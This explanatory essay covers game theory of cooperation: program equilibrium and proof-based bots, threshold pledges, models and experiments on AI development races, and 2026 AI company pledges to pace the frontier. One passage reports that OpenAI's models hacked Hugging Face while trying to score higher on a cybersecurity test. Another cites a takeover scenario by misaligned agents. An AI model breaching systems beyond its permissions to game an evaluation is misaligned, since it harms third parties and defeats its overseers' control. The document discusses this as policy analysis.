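Howard wanted to make sense of an argument Anatol Rapoport made in the 1960s. He argued that two fully rational players in the same position should reach the same conclusion, just as two good students will get the same answer to a sum. Either both will cooperate or both will defect, so each should cooperate. Many people find this unconvincing because one player's choice has no effect on the other's. Howard replaced the players with computer programs and did not assume they were rational.

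He imagined a tournament in which each program receives the text of its opponent's program before choosing. If both programs take the obvious approach of simulating the opponent to see what it does, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Ann and Ben started from the same regress, but here it stops the players from choosing at all.

Howard's solution was a program he called MIRROR, which cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. To make this comparison, the program can't just contain a full copy of its own text, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard avoided this by writing the instructions twice, first as instructions and then in quotation marks. The program checks whether the opponent's text consists of the quoted passage followed by the same passage in quotation marks.

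In one of his examples, a player scores 2 for joint cooperation, 1 for joint defection, 3 for exploiting the other player and 0 for being exploited. Five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect all play each other once. Each MIRROR scores 13, from four games of joint cooperation and five of joint defection, while each defector scores 9. A small group of invaders can't exploit a population of MIRRORs. Mimicry doesn't work either, because the label MIRROR checks for is the whole program, so any program with it will cooperate.

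R. P. McAfee had found the same result independently in 1984, and Moshe Tennenholtz reached it again in 2004 and introduced the term "program equilibrium". *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes this as an ordinary equilibrium in the game of choosing which program to submit. Two MIRRORs are in program equilibrium because a player who replaced hers with any other program would lose the other's cooperation. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

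But MIRROR cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If Ben adds a comment or a few extra spaces to his copy, the two programs will defect against each other, although nothing important has changed. Ann and Ben have to submit exactly the same text, and endlessly many texts would do. MIRROR therefore replaces their prisoner's dilemma with a coordination problem, much like choosing where to meet.

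Howard suggested that programs could compare only the part of their code that decides what to do in a prisoner's dilemma. He also pointed out that two different programs could recognise each other. Either method would let more programs cooperate, but someone still has to decide in advance which program texts to accept.

He found that cooperation is also possible when one program runs on a much faster computer. The fast program can predict what the slow one will do and copy it. A slow program that accounts for this does best by cooperating, because it gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. But two equally fast programs can't both use this method, and for any program that stops after a certain number of steps, another could simulate it for longer.

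### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that can cooperate without having the same source code. The simplest, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proof must follow from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express facts about programs by representing them as numbers. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

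Suppose Ann and Ben each submit a version of FairBot. A result in logic called Löb's theorem guarantees that the two programs cooperate, even though each seems to need a proof about the other before it can do anything. Without the theorem, joint cooperation and joint defection both look consistent with how the programs work.

Let □*x* mean "there is a proof of *x*". Löb's theorem states that if the axioms prove "if □*x*, then *x*", they also prove *x* itself. So they prove "if □*x*, then *x*" only for statements they already prove, although one might expect them to prove it for every statement, since whatever has a proof ought to be true.

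Let *a* mean that Ann's program cooperates with Ben's, and *b* that Ben's cooperates with Ann's. The axioms prove each line of this table:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If □*a*, then *b*; and if □*b*, then *a* | Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does |
| 2 | If □*a* and □*b*, then *a* and *b* | Line 1 |
| 3 | If □(*a* and *b*), then □*a* and □*b* | A proof of both statements gives a proof of each |
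| 4 | If □(*a* and *b*), then *a* and *b* | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | *a* and *b* | Line 4 and Löb's theorem |

Line 5 has a proof, which both programs can find, so both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. It depends on an asymmetry between the two outcomes, since FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect.

Two FairBots are also in program equilibrium, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains in restating the argument. If Ann replaced her FairBot with another program, Ben's would cooperate only if it could prove that the new program would too. She could therefore get at most what she already gets from joint cooperation.

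FairBot avoids MIRROR's problem with extra spaces because it responds to what a program will do, not how it is written. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are in different programming languages, and in some cases even if they use different axioms. A program can't search through infinitely many proofs, but Barasz and colleagues note that a version that checks every proof up to some length also works if the limit is high enough. That search could still take impractically long.

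FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which it could safely exploit. Barasz and colleagues therefore preferred PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators. The second proof needs an extra axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without it, PrudentBot couldn't prove that FairBot defects against a constant defector, because it couldn't show that no proof exists of the defector cooperating.

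In a population of FairBots, unconditional cooperators would do just as well as everyone else, so they could become common, and defectors could then exploit them. PrudentBot prevents this by exploiting unconditional cooperators itself. Danielson's favoured strategy, reciprocal cooperation, also prevents it, because it cooperates only with those whose cooperation depends on its own.

All these results assume that the program each side reads is the one that will play. If Ben could show Ann a FairBot and then run a program that always defects, he would successfully mimic a cooperator. People usually can't inspect each other's reasoning this way, so they tend to rely on promises.

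### "I will if you will"

Suppose that Ann and Ben each promise to cooperate if the other does. This sounds like just what two conditional cooperators should say. But there are two ways for both of them to keep their promises:

| What happens | Ann's promise | Ben's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Kept | Kept |
| Only Ann cooperates | Kept | Broken |
| Only Ben cooperates | Broken | Kept |
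| Neither cooperates | Kept | Kept |

Two players who will each cooperate only if the other does may both do nothing, and each can then truthfully say that they would have cooperated if the other had. The same ambiguity can affect AI companies' conditional pledges to slow down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a problem for players who can see each other's strategies. If both adopt the strategy "imitate the other player", their strategies don't determine whether they cooperate or defect.

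Such promises can still remove the temptation to cheat, but Ann and Ben must each expect the other to cooperate. Ann breaks her promise only if she defects while Ben cooperates, so if breaking a promise lowers the breaker's payoff by F, they are playing the stag hunt from earlier in this section, with a belief threshold of 1/F.

Nigel Howard, who studied conditional strategies in the 1970s, avoided the circle by putting them in a strict order, so that one player's strategy can depend on the other's but not the reverse. For example, Ann's strategy could be to imitate Ben, and Ben's could be to cooperate if Ann's strategy is to imitate him and to defect otherwise. Then both cooperate. But Ann and Ben would first have to settle who takes which role, because the theory doesn't assign the roles.

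Gauthier's constrained maximisers face the same problem. Even if Ann and Ben see each other's dispositions perfectly, each will cooperate only if the other is going to. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, points out that Gauthier treated coordination separately. In a 1975 paper, Gauthier discussed two people who must meet in London in 1910 but realise too late that trains from Leicester arrive at two stations at the same time. The Midland Railway ran more trains on that route, so both could treat its station as the obvious choice. Gauthier thought ordinary individual rationality was enough to solve such problems, and he used constrained maximisation only for cases like the prisoner's dilemma.

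Sugden argues that Gauthier should have applied it to both. Sugden sees constrained maximisation as a kind of team reasoning, so two people who recognise each other would ask what they should do together and immediately choose joint cooperation. Sugden's version seems preferable because Gauthier's cooperators need some way to settle on cooperation after they have recognised each other.

### Pledges that take effect at a threshold

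People can remove the ambiguity by changing what a promise depends on, without changing how they reason. Suppose Ann and Ben can each sign a pledge that reads "I will cooperate if both of us have signed this". The condition now depends on whether both signatures exist, not on what the other person is going to do. If both sign, both have to cooperate to keep their word, but if only one signs, neither has to do anything.

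If they always keep their pledges, and defect when no pledge applies, Ann's payoffs are:

| Ann's choice | Ben signs | Ben doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 3 | 2 |
| Don't sign | 2 | 2 |

Signing is never worse for her, and it is better if there is any chance that Ben will sign. Both refusing to sign is still an equilibrium, but a weak one, because neither would lose anything by signing alone.

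Ann might sign and then defect. Suppose that once both have signed, anyone who defects is penalised, whatever the other does. With these payoffs, she gains 1 by defecting whether or not Ben cooperates, so any penalty above 1 makes cooperation her best choice, whatever she expects him to do. But with "I will if you will", she could escape the penalty whenever he defected too.

In larger groups, the threshold must be chosen carefully. Suppose each of ten people can give up 3 to provide a benefit of 1 to every member, including herself. Each person loses 2 by cooperating, whatever the others do, but if all ten cooperate, each gains 7. The table shows what happens under two possible pledges, again assuming that people keep them and that nobody cooperates otherwise.

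| Pledge takes effect when | Stable outcome with cooperation | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| All ten have signed | All ten sign | 7 each |
| Six have signed | Exactly six sign | 3 for each signer, 6 for each of the others |

With a threshold of ten, nobody can benefit without contributing, and signers don't have to contribute unless everyone else signs too. But one person who is stubborn or holds out for better terms can stop the scheme. With a threshold of six, the scheme can go ahead even if four people refuse, but each person would prefer to be one of those four. Any threshold below four would be pointless for the signers, since three cooperators would only break even.

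Everyone must also be able to see when the pledge has taken effect. If people sign in a public register, the sixth signature can make it common knowledge among them that the six are bound. If they send their signatures by post, some may not know that the threshold has been reached and may hold back without meaning to cheat. The pledge must also state clearly enough what counts as cooperating. If Ann and Ben sign a pledge to "help with the harvest" and Ben turns up for an hour, their neighbours may not agree on whether he kept his word. If they would still trust him, Ann has as little reason to help him as Hume's farmer had.

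## When competing AI developers face a coordination problem

Suppose two companies are developing ever more capable AI, and both think they are moving too fast to do it safely. Shared expectations can help them slow down if they are in a stag hunt, but not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each will keep racing even if it is confident the other will slow down. If a disaster is unlikely enough, both may instead expect to earn more by racing than by slowing down together, which leaves them no financial reason to coordinate.

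### Two firms and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, built a model that covers all three cases. Two firms each choose, at every moment, how fast to develop their technology, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety, which could stand for alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level of safety. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk stays the same or rises as the leader gets further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

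Pacing, a term that became common in 2026, means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. In the model, a firm whose capabilities are level with safety work paces by developing at speed *g*.

Before any disaster, a firm's profit at each moment is

exp(*α* × its own capability − *β* × its rival's capability),

where *α* is greater than *β* and both are positive. Its own progress raises its profit, and its rival's progress lowers it. Future profits count for less, at a discount rate *r*.

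Suppose *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2, and the risk of disaster is a constant *λ* whenever the leader is above safety. Both firms start level with safety. Suppose first that each must choose permanently between pacing and racing. If a firm's profit starts at 1 and grows at rate *k*, its expected total is 1/(*r* + *λ* − *k*). When both pace, *k* is 1/2 and there is no risk, so each gets 1/2.5 = 0.400. When both race, *k* is 1, so if *λ* is 0.9, each gets 1/2.9 = 0.345.

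| Risk above safety | Both pace | Both race | Race while the other paces | Pace while the other races | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.556 | 0.303 | Racing is best for each firm and for both together |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.256 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.238 | Stag hunt |

The game changes when the risk reaches (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) = 0.5 and again at (1 − *g*)*α* = 1. In the stag hunt, a firm's belief threshold is about 72%, so pacing isn't a safe choice even at a risk of 1.2.

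### What changes when the firms can react

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm sees the other's capability immediately and can change speed at any time. They compare two strategies, racing and pacing. A firm that races always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms with equal capability race until they reach the level of safety, then advance at the same rate as safety. If they are slightly above that level, they pause until safety catches up. If one firm is behind the other, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses its best response.

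A pair of strategies is an equilibrium here only if neither firm has a reason to deviate at any position, including positions they would never normally reach. The results depend on the effective risk, which is the constant risk that would give racing from the safety threshold the same value as it has under the actual risks.

| Effective risk | With the numbers above | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, and firms level with safety can't sustain pacing |
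| From there to (1 − *g*)*α* | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not |

These are the same two cutoffs as before. In the middle range, firms face a prisoner's dilemma if they must choose once and for all, but a coordination problem if they can react to each other. Repetition changed Skyrms's game in the same way. At a risk of 0.9, a firm gets 0.400 if both firms keep pacing. If it starts racing, it gets 0.417 only if its rival keeps pacing forever, and 0.345 if the rival sees this and races too.

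Racing remains an equilibrium in the middle range even though both firms would earn more by pacing, and one firm can't solve this by setting an example. In one of the paper's cases, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival never stops racing. The leader's payoff is 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would have got by racing throughout, because the short period of safety it gained was worth less than the lead it lost.

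Above the upper cutoff, that period of safety is worth more than the lead. A leader would slow down for a while even if its rival were certain to race, so we can't expect both firms to race from every position.

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 1/2 to 3/4, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so firms facing a risk of 0.3 can sustain pacing. Greater patience also makes pacing easier to sustain, or at least no harder. But firms can wait too long for pausing to benefit them. With *g* at 1/2 and a constant risk of 0.9, two firms already ahead of safety do better by pausing only if safety will catch up within about 0.12 units of time. If it would take longer, they race even under the pacing strategy.

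The model assumes that firms care only about their own profits, which is pessimistic. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. The assumption that both firms know the risk is optimistic, however. If one firm thinks the risk is 0.9 and the other thinks it is 0.3, the second sees no reason to pace.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

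AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag *L* before a new capability becomes public and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm can race during the lag while its rival, seeing nothing wrong, continues to pace. By the time the rival notices and starts racing, the firm has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* that the rival can never make up.

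With a constant risk of 0.9, breaking away is worth 0.345 if there is no lag. Its value rises with the lag and exceeds the 0.400 from pacing once the lag is more than about 0.61. Above that lag, both firms would still prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but neither would stick to it, so they are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

Even a shorter lag means that a firm needs more confidence in its rival. Suppose the rival will either race from the start or pace until it sees the other firm racing, and the firm has the same two options. Its belief threshold then depends on the lag:

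| Lag | Racing against a rival that starts by pacing | Pacing at first against a rival that races | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.347 | 0.341 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 0.360 | 0.316 | 42% |
| 0.3 | 0.382 | 0.284 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.269 | 94% |
| Over 0.61 | Over 0.400 | Under 0.265 | None |

Pacing passes the even-odds test only if the lag is below about 0.13. The unit of time is arbitrary, so the pattern matters more than the figures. If firms can see each other's progress almost immediately, a firm risks very little by trying to cooperate, because it can soon start racing too if it turns out to be wrong about its rival. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedding outside evaluators in the companies could shorten the lag.

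### Doubts about whether the rival will ever stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a race between two firms in which a firm that stops can never restart. The danger comes only from developing the technology further, so it ends when both firms stop. When the risk is high compared with the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does, and the problem becomes one of "coordination, not competition". If each can immediately see the other stop, and it is common knowledge that both are rational, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and want to stop too.

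Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that news of a stop takes time to arrive, and that each firm might be an irrational type that never stops. In their main numerical example, if the news takes 2 units of time on average, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

| Probability that the rival is rational | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both firms always race until disaster strikes |
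| About 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop immediately or race for ever |
| Above about 17% | Two rational firms may still race for ever, but this becomes unlikely as trust grows |

At a probability of 50%, the chance that two rational firms race for ever is at most about 4%. This little trust is enough because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing for ever. Unlike in the electronic mail game, doubts about rationality can only do harm here, because an irrational firm never stops.

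Faster news can also make cooperation harder, because a firm loses less by waiting to see its rival stop first. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is rational. They can agree to stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time, but not if it takes between 0.56 and 2.3, since each would rather wait for the other. Below 0.56, cooperation becomes possible again, because a firm can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow quickly. In this example, though, the problem arises only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational between about 7% and 12%, so the example is a weak argument against transparency.

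### How people and language models behave in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired online participants in a simple race. Each participant played a company that chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 point in a round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

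The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk *m* of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

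The expected length of a race is nine rounds, so two players who always choose Safe average 50 + 9 = 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe average 68(1 − *m*). If one always chooses Unsafe and the other always chooses Safe, they average 121.6(1 − *m*) and 5.4. Fernández Domingos and Han calculated that if these were the only two strategies, "both safe" would be an equilibrium when *m* was at least 0.515, and "both unsafe" when it was at most 0.921. The same payoffs give four different games:

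| Maximum risk | Game with only these two strategies |
|---|---|
| Below 0.132 | Unsafe is best for each player and for both together |
| 0.132 to 0.515 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.515 to 0.921 | Coordination problem with two equilibria |
| Above 0.921 | Safe is best for each player and for both together |

The players therefore have a coordination problem at maximum risks of 60% and 90%. The belief threshold for choosing Safe is about 68% in the first case and only 3% in the second. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference between the two higher risks, although they had predicted one before collecting the data and the lower threshold at 90% might lead us to expect much safer behaviour there. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand,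 didn't predict their choices.

One reason may be that people have more than two strategies. Against someone who always chooses Safe, a player can choose Unsafe once, stay half a step ahead and win with very little risk of a setback. Because of strategies like this, always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels.

The best predictor of a participant's choice was the opponent's previous choice. A participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent chose Unsafe, controlling for the participant's own last choice and position in the race. The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had just chosen Safe, but this effect was barely significant in one version and not significant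 in another. These analyses were also exploratory.

In the experiment, unlike in the situation people worry about with AI, only the winner could suffer a setback, and only because of their own choices. One player's restraint therefore did nothing to protect the other. The players also had no way to make promises.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, the human participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. Players with similar averages could still behave differently. The opponent's last choice was by far the best predictor of what people did, but it was little help in predicting what GPT-5.4-nano would do.

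The models' choices also depended heavily on how their instructions described the company's executive. Among the models tested this way, changing the description from highly cautious to highly willing to take risks raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a different, small model, which recalled the rules 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. For now, simulated races between language models are a poor guide to what people or companies would do.

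### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma after all?

A common argument against slowing down is that if one company slows down, its rivals will press ahead. Fudenberg and Koh attribute versions of it to Marc Andreessen, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Tyler Cowen. But a hunter in a stag hunt has the same reason not to cooperate if he expects the other to chase a hare. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if a company would press ahead even when certain that its rivals would slow down.

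It might do so because it thinks the danger is small, or because it hopes to build a lead before anyone notices. Rivalry also matters. The two cutoffs in the model are (1 − *g*)*β* apart, so the more a rival's progress hurts a firm, the wider the range of risks at which a once-and-for-all choice would be a prisoner's dilemma. Some earlier models of AI races, such as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), do have developers decide just once how much safety to sacrifice for speed.

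Whether that is realistic depends on how much time companies have to react. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models a race with no end, so a firm that breaks away always faces its rival's response. If the first company to reach some level of capability could permanently shut out the others, it might win before they could respond, and the threat of a race would no longer deter it. So the race looks more like a coordination problem while progress is gradual and visible, and more like a prisoner's dilemma if a short, secret effort could decide it.

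Companies may also be able to change the game. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) worried that competition would lead companies to invest too little in safety. They listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely, each of which corresponds to something in the once-and-for-all game. The figures below are for a risk of 0.9.

| Condition | What it changes |
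|---|---|
| High trust | Raises the probability that the other firm will pace |
| Shared upside | Raises the 0.400 from pacing together |
| Low exposure | Raises the 0.256 from pacing while the other races |
| Low advantage | Lowers the 0.417 from racing while the other paces |
| Shared downside | Lowers the 0.345 from racing together |

Their recommendations included joint research and more outside oversight of AI development. Trust alone can't get a firm to pace with these payoffs, since a firm certain that its rival will pace still gets more by racing. A larger shared upside or a smaller advantage from racing would first have to close the gap between 0.400 and 0.417. After that, how much each firm trusts the other could decide the outcome.

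## What AI companies' 2026 pledges to slow down made known

Whether AI companies slow down can depend on how much they trust each other, but each can judge its rivals only by what they say and do. In 2026 the leaders of several companies publicly endorsed a slower pace. Their statements revealed much more about what they wanted than about what they would do.

### Before September

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a short introduction, the centre wrote that it also wanted to "create common knowledge" of the growing number of experts and public figures who took such risks seriously. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed. Each could see the others' names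 on the same list, so it became common knowledge that all three had publicly acknowledged the danger. But the signatories had not promised to do anything, and the three men's companies kept building more capable models.

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it expected to slow down if other developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic was in effect denying that it was in a prisoner's dilemma. Rivals who believed the announcement had some reason to hope that Anthropic wouldn't use their restraint to get ahead. But if each company promises only to slow down if the others do, they can all keep racing without breaking their promises. The companies also had no reliable way to verify each other's progress.

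On 28 July, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,100 people had signed it at launch, and Fortune (2026) put the number above 1,200 the next day. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down* reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

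According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, the signatories argued that competitive pressure prevents any single company or country from slowing down alone. After the letter, each company could expect many people at its rivals to welcome a joint slowdown, but it also had public evidence that its rivals thought going first was impossible. Most of the signatories also had no power to decide what their employers would do.

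OpenAI had already paused its own training. Its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the breach forced the pause. The people who signed the letter seem to have thought they faced a coordination problem rather than the prisoner's dilemma in the headline. One of them, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down".

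Rivals could have drawn either conclusion from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in early September. The company described how AI was speeding up its research, but said this did not make rapid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, an outcome to pursue. It also reported strong progress towards having an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Nine hours in September

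On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He had thought this made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face incident had also convinced him that a group of AI agents that was as badly misaligned but more capable might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

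*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the replies to Amodei's essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. on the US East Coast. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer of the Grok models, quoted it and wrote "Dario is right". Musk's support was a surprise because he had stayed out of more recent industry-wide calls for a slowdown, though he had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed towards the right path, though "the details need working through".

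By Lewis's clauses, these posts were a basis for common knowledge of something. Anyone running a leading AI company had reason to believe that the exchange had taken place. The leaders had made their remarks in public and referred to Amodei or his essay, and the press covered them heavily, so each also had reason to believe that the others had seen the exchange. The remaining clause concerns what the posts indicated, and the answer differs from claim to claim:

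| Claim | Did the posts indicate it? |
|---|---|
| The four leaders publicly favoured a slower pace | Yes, all four wrote this or endorsed an essay that did |
| Anthropic would admit outside evaluators | Yes, Amodei committed the company to it immediately |
| All four companies would slow down | No, they agreed on what the industry should do |
| How much they would slow down | No, Amodei wrote only that progress would "still seem fast" |
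| What would start or end a slowdown | No, nobody named an event |

Altman's later remarks were no more specific about how much to slow down. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes him as saying that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be". A rival can't check whether a company has done this, because nobody can observe how fast the company would otherwise have gone.

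The posts were also weaker evidence of the companies' intentions than they might seem. Like the hare hunter in Aumann's stag hunt, a company that plans to race does better if its rivals hold back, so it has a reason to praise pacing too. This could matter even if all four leaders were sincere, because each might still wonder whether another was not.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter. A company that expected to compete mainly with Meta had therefore learned little from the posts about the competition it would face.

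### Evaluators and the White House Accord

As the first step in Amodei's plan, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training methods as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Altman called the arrangement a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do it too.

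Evaluators could make one company's private information common knowledge among its rivals. If they announced that Anthropic had stopped a training run, OpenAI and Google would both learn this, and each would know that the other had learned it. This works only if evaluators are free to publish what they find.

The evaluation organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

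Rivals therefore had to rely on METR's judgement. That may be enough, because a company's confidence only has to reach its belief threshold. But the evidence that would best reassure rivals may also help them catch up, so Anthropic's reason for the redactions will apply whenever evaluators look closely at a leading company.

The US government then gave companies shared deadlines. On 29 September President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

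These deadlines have an advantage over the September posts because everyone can see whether a company has met one and knows when to look. They also apply to Meta, which had stayed out of the September exchange. But they concern supervision, and a company could meet both while developing AI as fast as it can.

### A delay and a speed limit

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to areas such as alignment. Amodei denied that any incident had caused the delay. According to *Anthropic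 Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic would extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by January.

Amodei made the announcement in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed that a law on frontier AI include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and general rules for pacing. Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days, according to 凤凰网's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese news report. Regulators could extend this waiting period. Amodei wanted to prevent a cycle in which each model builds the next without people taking part in or understanding the process.

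Anthropic adopted a 14-day version voluntarily, as an experiment. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable.

This pledge is much more definite than a promise to go slower. It specifies what event starts the wait, how long the wait lasts and what Anthropic may not do. But Anthropic has to decide whether a model advances the frontier, and outsiders can't see the restricted work, so rivals will need evaluators to tell them whether Anthropic has kept the pledge.

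The two-week waiting period is also very short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposed that once recursive self-improvement takes off, six more generations of models might be enough to reach a dangerous level, in which case the waiting periods would add up to 84 days. He compared the first essay's proposal to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and decided after reading the second that slowing to 85 would have been more accurate. Amodei's defence is that even two weeks rules out the tightest cycle, in which a model starts improving its successor as soon as its own training ends. This is a real but modest restriction, and Amodei himself wants the law to require at least four times as long.

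OpenAI replied within hours by proposing two safety principles for the whole industry. A rival could learn from this that OpenAI still supported pacing, but not that it had postponed anything.

### Agreeing on what to measure

Companies can't agree to stop at a limit unless they can tell when each has reached it. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity as a common measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published OpenAI's results. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Researchers usually report its logarithm, also called the loss, which is lower when predictions are better. Pachocki accepted that publishing these figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he thought shared safety measures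 were urgent enough to justify it.

Pachocki also proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to the tools that monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. He expected major new capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. Unlike the September posts, the proposal linked a stopping point to a condition for continuing, but he left it to the industry to decide what the limits and milestones should be.

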